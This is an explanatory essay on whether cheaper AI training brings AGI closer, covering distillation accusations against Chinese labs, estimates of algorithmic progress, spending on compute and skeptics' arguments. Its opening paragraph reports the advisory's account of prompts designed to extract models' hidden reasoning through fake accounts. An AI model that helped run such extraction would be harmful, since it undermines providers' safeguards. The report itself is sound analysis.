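In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies listed the American models each company had allegedly used and described fake accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to reveal hidden reasoning. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies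 build models, and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless but defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

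The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million excludes the cost of data it got through distillation. If the allegation is true, that cost belongs on the list of things the figure omits, but it doesn't show that copying made V3's training cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even that many would be under 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pre-training, and processing them would take as much compute as processing the same amount of other text. Distilled data would matter more in post-training, where a small amount of good data can change a model's behavior a lot.

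It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published disclosures don't measure it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that Chinese organizations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. According to Reuters, wider use of distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, because Chinese developers can draw on their American rivals' abilities when building their own models. The newsletter Interconnects says followers also benefit from buying training data later, at a steep discount, after the leading labs have paid huge sums for it.

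Outsiders can look for signs of copying in a model's writing, for example by comparing the words and phrases it uses unusually often with those other models favor. This evidence suggests that DeepSeek may have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Epoch AI's author was unsure how much weight to give it. A better way to test a claimed saving is for another developer to try to get the same result with the published method, without using outputs from the model suspected of being copied.

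### The first AGI and the tenth

Cheap copying probably has very little effect on when the first AGI arrives. Nobody can distill a model that doesn't exist yet, so the first developer to reach AGI must do so without a teacher model at that level. Copying could still affect the date indirectly, in either direction. A follower that catches up by copying has more compute left for original research, and an additional serious competitor could bring the date forward. But if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, the leaders have less reason to pay for the research behind it.

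Copying could still make the tenth AGI arrive sooner. Suppose the first developer spends $10 billion on its AGI, the tenth can afford only $1 billion, and the cost halves every year. The tenth developer then has to wait about 3.3 years. If distilling the first AGI cuts the cost to a quarter, the wait falls to about 1.3 years, while the date of the first AGI stays the same. The numbers are invented, but they show how a saving can help the next nine developers a great deal without helping the first. They also show why the first developer, despite spending so much, might have only a short time to act alone or hold back.

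The wait could be longer if the leader keeps its best model private or sells it only to selected customers. In the September advisory, the agencies suggested that companies secretly give suspected copiers slightly worse answers. Copies also tend to be weakest in breadth, where AGI demands the most. A copy that matches the original on popular benchmarks but has gaps elsewhere would fail Legg's test for minimal AGI, in which teams spend months searching for weak points. Its developer would have to fill those gaps by paying for its own training.

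## Compare the saving with the usual rate of progress

Training gets cheaper every year, so a cheap model is notable only if the saving exceeds the usual decline. Published estimates of that decline range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The basic method is to pick a level of performance and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Measuring compute instead of dollars excludes savings from cheaper chips, so the remaining gain comes from better methods and data.

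In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this to image recognition. They measured how much compute later open-source models needed to match the score of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3× |
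| MobileNet | 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44× |

A 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. The compute needed for some other tasks fell faster, though over shorter periods. In translation, a transformer used 1/61 of the compute to beat a system from three years earlier. In the board game Go, AlphaZero used an eighth of the compute to match AlphaGo Zero, a program from one year earlier.

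The measured rate of progress depends on which performance level the researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better methods look unimportant if the level is easy, because an old method can reach it with a bit more compute, but all-important if the level is hard, because the old method might need an almost unlimited amount. OpenAI pointed out that the count begins only once some model has reached the level. It therefore leaves out a breakthrough that makes an ability possible for the first time, even if that was the greater achievement. So anyone who uses these trends to predict AGI is extrapolating from abilities that AI already had.

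For language models, the standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They started from a scaling law:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that the effect of each parameter and each token grew by a fixed percentage every year, and found the percentages that best fitted hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year.

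### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the range of estimates at 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each score on an index of many benchmarks, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. When Scher weighted the lines by how much he trusted each one, the average was about 60-fold a year.

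| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess at the current rate | 4× | None |
| MIRI, December 2025 | All training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | |
| MIRI's forecast for the next year | All training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

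The last row is Ho's own best guess, which he said might change with what he'd had for breakfast.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, while Scher's figure includes post-training, which has improved a great deal since developers began training models to reason. Ho lists one estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. These models also use far more compute when they run, which a count of training compute does not include.

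Benchmark scores also tend to rise faster than general ability. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with Meta's older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 can probably recall more obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that.

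Data is also scarce. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, so each line may rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need their own assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, later argued that because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

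Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the cost of reaching an existing level of capability falls for later developers. That cost can fall faster than the leaders' own methods improve, because followers can learn from the leaders' outputs. Forecasting the first AGI requires the leaders' rate of improvement.

### DeepSeek-V3 against the trend

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 beat it on key benchmarks after training with less than a tenth of the GPU time, as *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reported. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama and 2.788 million for V3. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also puts V3's compute at a tenth of Llama's, and uses the comparison to illustrate that models get three times cheaper to develop each year.

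The arithmetic doesn't fit that description. At threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

and five months should bring a gain of only

3^(5/12) ≈ 1.6

On this comparison V3 was about 6.3 times as efficient as the trend predicted. A faster trend leaves less to explain:

| Assumed gain per year | Expected in five months | Time for a tenfold gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
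| 3× | 1.6× | 2.1 years | 6.3× |
| 4× | 1.8× | 1.7 years | 5.6× |
| 10× | 2.6× | 1 year | 3.8× |
| 60× | 5.5× | 7 months | 1.8× |

V3 looks ahead of the trend even if efficiency usually improves sixtyfold a year, but Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline for this comparison. A trend in efficiency follows the best method available at each date, and Meta didn't use it. Llama is a conventional model that uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, although DeepSeek had already published V2, with its mixture of experts and compressed attention. Much of the tenfold gap therefore already existed in July 2024 because the two developers had chosen different methods. Spreading the whole gap over the next five months wrongly counts that difference as progress made in those months.

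Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* makes a similar point about the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took around twice V3's compute and scored much worse. It attributes the difference to features that Llama lacked, and perhaps to V3's better data. Scher's estimate drew the same kind of objection, because it started from inefficient models such as Grok. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that gains were still 16- to 26-fold a year at score levels without those models.

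GPT-4 is a better baseline, because OpenAI was the leader when it released the model in March 2023. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 used about a sixth of that 21 months later, while a trend of threefold savings a year predicts a 6.8-fold reduction over the same period. V3 is also clearly the better model, so its real gain was more than sixfold, but most of the large surplus over the trend disappears with this baseline.

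Amodei compared V3 with American models from the year before. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he estimated that, with costs falling fourfold a year, a model three to four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have appeared by then. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so a V3 that cost about eight times less would be "on trend". He wrote that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3's $5.6 million was five to nine times less, which is little or no saving beyond the trend.

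The factor of two is Amodei's judgment, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also concluded that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

The general rule is:

surplus = saving ÷ rᵗ

where r is the yearly gain that a forecast assumes and t is the time in years since the baseline model. The forecast already includes rᵗ, so only a surplus above 1 is news. Since a trend averages over small steps and occasional large ones, even a single surplus of 2 or 3 is weak evidence that the trend itself has changed.

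### Where the measured gains come from

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year seems too high. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, but Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that the two don't look that different as algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the gains. They began with a small transformer, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the method of tracking word order. Most were worth less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so although multiplying them all, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, gave a factor of 21.7, the changes together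 reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9.

That left most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some improvements matter more in bigger training runs. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all under 30 million parameters, on the same web text. The error above the unavoidable minimum followed these curves, where C is training compute:

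LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Its compute advantage at equal error grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the compute the LSTM uses, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the advantage. A transformer with older components had almost the same scaling exponent as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so the modern components help about equally at every size.

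The other gain that depends on scale comes from dividing a compute budget better between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Their rule is called compute-optimal training, or "Chinchilla" scaling after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones.

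Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Compute-optimal training | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The total is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and two changes account for 88% of it. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between this total and Ho's estimate might come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

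On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few inventions whose benefits grew with compute budgets. Those budgets rose about fourfold a year for notable models. A developer that stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law, the rule of thumb for chip progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the paper's figures, makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the actual path of rising compute but every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

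The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. A fast trend measured against an old design therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement on current models.

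The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 2023 figures extend the curves by four orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of that gain. The gain from mixture of experts may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, rising with compute.

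The study also has no experiments on data, stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete, because in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that more easily.

### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Three widely quoted figures seem to confirm each other: Ho's halving every eight months, Amodei's fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress* (2025). In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that they describe three different things. He sorts the improvements like this:

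| Source of improvement | Example | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method, beyond the transformer and compute-optimal training | Mixture of experts | Under 10× since 2018, about 30% a year |
| Handling long texts | Compressed attention | Important, but no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Low-precision arithmetic | Can be large, but has a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written, synthetic or distilled text | Important, but no figure |
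| New kinds of training | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Not really a matter of efficiency |

Byrnes uses Gundlach's result to explain Ho's figure. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times greater at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, Ho's method, as Byrnes understands it, would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything in between.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. A company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips, and the extra traffic between them might cut this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, their work is useful, and the company might call it a 1.5-fold gain. But anyone who separately counts the new chips as running at 60% of capacity has already included that gain. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would also multiply to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable.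 He admits that he has never trained a language model and that it feels odd to lecture Amodei on this.

The third figure concerns inference. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall a year to algorithms. Byrnes accepts this but credits mostly distillation, in which small models learn from the biggest ones and so improve as those do. A reader objected that distillation should give small models a single jump, after which they improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that as the large models improve, developers can distill them into smaller models that reach the same score, so the price keeps falling.

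As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, core methods for 5, tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

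Byrnes changed several estimates in response to readers. One reported that large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later runs. That is less than a twofold improvement, while Byrnes had allowed up to 20-fold for tuning. He rewrote that part to say that engineers work hard just to keep the percentage steady as clusters grow. The same reader named more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer. Gundlach replied that the team had deliberately ended the paper's coverage in mid-2023, and Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

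One reader questioned the categories, arguing that synthetic data comes from algorithms and that problems for reinforcement learning are useless until someone invents a way to learn from them. Another pointed out that Amodei had given fourfold as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years. In the same essay, Amodei cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first.

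A later experiment supports Byrnes on the importance of data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of recipe and data, using one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold saving and better recipes a 3.7-fold saving. Together they gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the two. But the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the tests were fairly easy. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for big models, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made big training runs possible.

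These distinctions affect which rate to use in the surplus formula. Byrnes's 30% a year covers only core methods, while a real model's saving usually also includes better data and the benefits of scale. Almost any cheap model would look like a breakthrough against that rate, which implies only a 1.1-fold gain in five months. Ho's threefold rate is a closer match for a saving in pre-training. The tenfold rate is closer for a reasoning model judged by its benchmark scores, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

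## Follow the saved money

A developer that finds a cheaper way to train can keep the money it saves, put it into a bigger model, or spend it on serving more users. Only the bigger model directly advances the frontier, though serving more users may bring in enough revenue to pay for one later.

Companies often choose one of the other two options. Meta seems likely to keep some of its next saving. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) quotes Meta's October forecast that its AI system Muse would become more than 10 times as cost-efficient to run within a year, which would make Muse profitable once revenue had grown. OpenAI passed a saving on to its customers. After making two of its models more efficient to run, it announced price cuts of 80% on Luna, its cheapest model, and 20% on the mid-range Terra (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

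Lower prices can greatly increase a model's use. OpenRouter runs a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Its *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that during summer discounts, daily use rose 13.8-fold for OpenAI's Luna and 5.6-fold for its Terra. But OpenAI took most of its new market share from other labs, so the increase is weak evidence that people spent more on AI overall.

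### Does a lower price raise or lower spending?

When DeepSeek's R1 came out, many commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Efficiency makes the products that depend on the resource cheaper, so people buy more of them, and this "rebound" can outweigh the original saving.

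In February 2025, Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his argument. No economic law requires the rebound to be that large. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has tended to just save drivers money. These examples don't show which market AI will resemble.

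Epoch AI preferred to ask how easily AI can replace other things people pay for. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI gets 1% cheaper relative to other goods, people use about σ% more of it relative to those goods. If the price falls threefold, relative use rises by a factor of 3^σ. Each unit costs a third as much, so relative spending changes by:

3^σ ÷ 3 = 3^(σ−1)

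| σ | Use of AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.58× |
| 1 | 3× | 1× |
| 2 | 9× | 3× |

If the price fell because of a better method, each unit of AI also needs a third as much compute, so at a constant price per chip the last column shows the change in compute as well as in spending. At σ = 0.5, people use 1.7 times as much AI on 42% fewer chips, which is roughly what Nvidia's investors feared. Chip sales rise when σ is above 1.

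Nobody has measured σ for AI as a whole, but researchers have estimated how buyers respond to prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Their best estimate, based on daily price differences between companies that offer the same model, is that a 1% price cut raised use by slightly more than 1%, so spending hardly changed. Some of that response was probably customers switching sellers, so the whole market may respond even less. *State of AI* (2026), also based on OpenRouter data, found that overall demand responded little to price, although total use of some very cheap models soared.

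Those are short-run responses, and buyers may respond more over several years. Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of abilities matching the best of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, but the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant, because customers had mostly moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. That gives developers a reason to spend savings on stronger models.

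### What happened to computers

Computers provide a much longer record of falling prices. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 devices by their speed on standard tasks. The baseline was a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure.

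According to Epoch AI, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% by early 2025. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that σ was above 1 in the early decades and has been below 1 since.

Computing's share of the economy shrank for more than a decade while computing was still getting much cheaper, so that drop didn't happen because computers stopped getting cheaper. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after 2000 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

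Epoch AI suggests that people had bought most of the computing they wanted. A second mobile phone is much less useful than the first, however cheap it is. Spending grows again when someone invents a new use, so σ isn't a fixed property of computers and could change for AI too.

### Whether AI will follow the same curve

AI could level off in the same way. Once nearly everyone has a good chatbot for routine tasks, a method that halves the compute per answer would mainly halve the compute bill. Developers would have little reason to reinvest the saving, because customers wouldn't pay much more for a better chatbot.

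The case against this is that AI may be able to do people's jobs. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying workers, 100 times the share spent on computing hardware. If AI could do all that work, employers would have reason to spend at least as much on compute as they now spend on wages. A cheaper training method would then increase spending, because big training runs would produce better models and more employers would find AI cheaper than hiring.

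Epoch AI expected the second outcome, but its argument for a very large rise in spending is slightly circular as evidence about AGI. It depends on AI becoming able to replace most workers, which is close to the definition of AGI. Someone who thinks known methods will never produce AGI should expect AI to follow the path of earlier computers. But investors who believe AGI is coming can fund larger models for years, even if they turn out to be wrong.

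### What companies actually spent

The fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025 reflected a prediction that we can now check. The best public figures are for capital expenditure ("capex") by hyperscalers, the large cloud and internet companies. Capex is spending on long-lasting things such as buildings and chips.

Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025) put the combined quarterly capital spending of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $78 billion that autumn, up 89% in a year. A year later, Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion in one quarter for those three and Amazon, up 84%. He thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

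Annual totals differ because analysts include different companies and payments. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* includes Oracle and equipment acquired through finance leases. The investment company Vanguard publishes another series in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
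| Epoch AI, five companies | | Nearly $500 billion | $770 billion if the trend continued |
| Vanguard | $241 billion | $416 billion | $777 billion |
| Fitzgerald, four companies | | | $720–740 billion, from company forecasts |

The prediction that cheaper training would reduce demand for AI hardware was wrong, at least for the next two years. But the figures don't show that cheaper training caused capex to rise. By Epoch AI's count, it had been growing about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so most of the growth might have happened without DeepSeek.

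Capital spending also doesn't show how much money went into stronger models. Some of it isn't for AI, and much of the AI hardware runs other companies' software or the systems that select what people see on social media. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

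The size of training runs is better evidence of where the savings went. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Training methods were also becoming more efficient, by about threefold a year for language models. If developers had kept all those savings and trained models of the same quality, their training runs would have shrunk. Instead they used the more efficient methods in much larger runs, so the most advanced models benefited from both better methods and more compute, at least up to early 2025.

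Serving users has also helped pay for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and part of a second one. The data centers' chips can serve customers or train models, so the deal doesn't show how much of the money will go toward a stronger model.

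Companies may keep more of what they save on training if money gets tight. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing 23% a year, while their cash spending on property and equipment was growing 70%. On those trends, the spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more that quarter than they took in. They can still borrow or sell shares, but lenders and shareholders might prefer profits to a bigger model.

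### When money isn't the limit

A company with plenty of money may still be unable to buy more compute. In October 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital spending was lower than analysts expected, partly because other companies delivered capacity late. Earlier in the year, Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reported that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it couldn't fulfil for lack of power. Chip production has limits too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor.

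These shortages limit physical compute, but a better method still gets more effective compute from the chips a developer has. The elasticity argument matters less here because the developer already has more work than its chips can handle. It will probably use any chip time it frees, but must still choose between training and serving users.

China is the clearest example of this. It has plenty of electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes as its advantage over the United States, but it lacks advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Its main chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing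 power than Nvidia. China's shortage is largely due to American export controls, which keep out the machines that make the densest chips.

The difference between the countries' data centers is much smaller when measured by power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of capacity for all kinds of computing in the United States and over 24 in China. An extra power station would help an American company without enough electricity to run its chips, but would do little for a Chinese company that has electricity and no chips.

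Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and the chips inside from chip sales. It puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity.

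Building more takes time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's earlier buildings took about two years each, from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation. It projects that two more buildings will bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 and add about $7 billion to its cost. A method 1.74 times as efficient would provide the same effective compute on the chips already there. If methods improve threefold a year, that takes about six months:

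log 1.74 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.5 years

By the same calculation, making up for Colossus 2's 14-fold lead would take 2.4 years, but only if Colossus 2's users don't improve their own methods in the meantime. A method may also work less well on different hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage by serving models more efficiently, for example by processing many requests at once. It also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

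American developers could face a similar limit on a larger scale. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's supply, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

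If physical compute grew more slowly, better methods would account for more of the progress. With physical compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If physical compute only doubled each year, effective compute would still grow sixfold, and methods' share of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would rise from 44% to 61%. This assumes methods keep improving at the same rate, which may be optimistic because researchers also need compute to test new ones.

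## Ask whether known methods can reach AGI at all

More efficient training directly brings AGI closer only if more effective compute is enough to reach it. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, cheaper versions of today's methods help only indirectly, for example by freeing chips for research. Skeptics have named specific abilities that they think scale can't supply, so we can at least partly test their case by checking whether larger models gain them.

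### What the skeptics think is missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened 24 researchers to report on the future of the field. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), the weaknesses they identified in AI included long-term planning, generalizing beyond the training data, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world.

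Continual learning means learning on the job. A developer normally fixes a model's parameters when training ends, so later experience doesn't change them. *Continual Learning* describes the usual workarounds, which put useful information into the model's prompt or fetch it from a store of documents. Once the prompt is full, some information drops out of it. The post's example is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. An employee who worked this way would have notes from earlier days but no more skill than on the first day.

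The AAAI panel also thought models lacked a structured "episodic" memory, the kind people have of particular events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Causal reasoning is a separate ability. It means knowing what would happen if something changed, not just which things usually occur together. The robotics chapter of the panel's report, AAAI (2025), argues that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns correlations, whereas one that acts can test its guesses about causes. But Alan Mackworth, who chaired that chapter, saw no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots and thought researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

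Marcus's main complaint is that today's models are unreliable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the AAAI report, suggested a possible cause in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He described the models as huge "feedforward circuits", in which information passes through layers in one direction. Such a circuit has to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, and it ends up like a lookup table with gaps. Russell thinks this is why ordinary people can easily beat Go programs that are supposed to be superhuman.

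Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Jacob Browning wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new, so he is less impressed by a high score that takes huge amounts of compute. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, he said that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cost about $30 per puzzle even in its efficient mode. The article adds that a model with enough compute might generate every possible answer and pick the best, which would take little reasoning.

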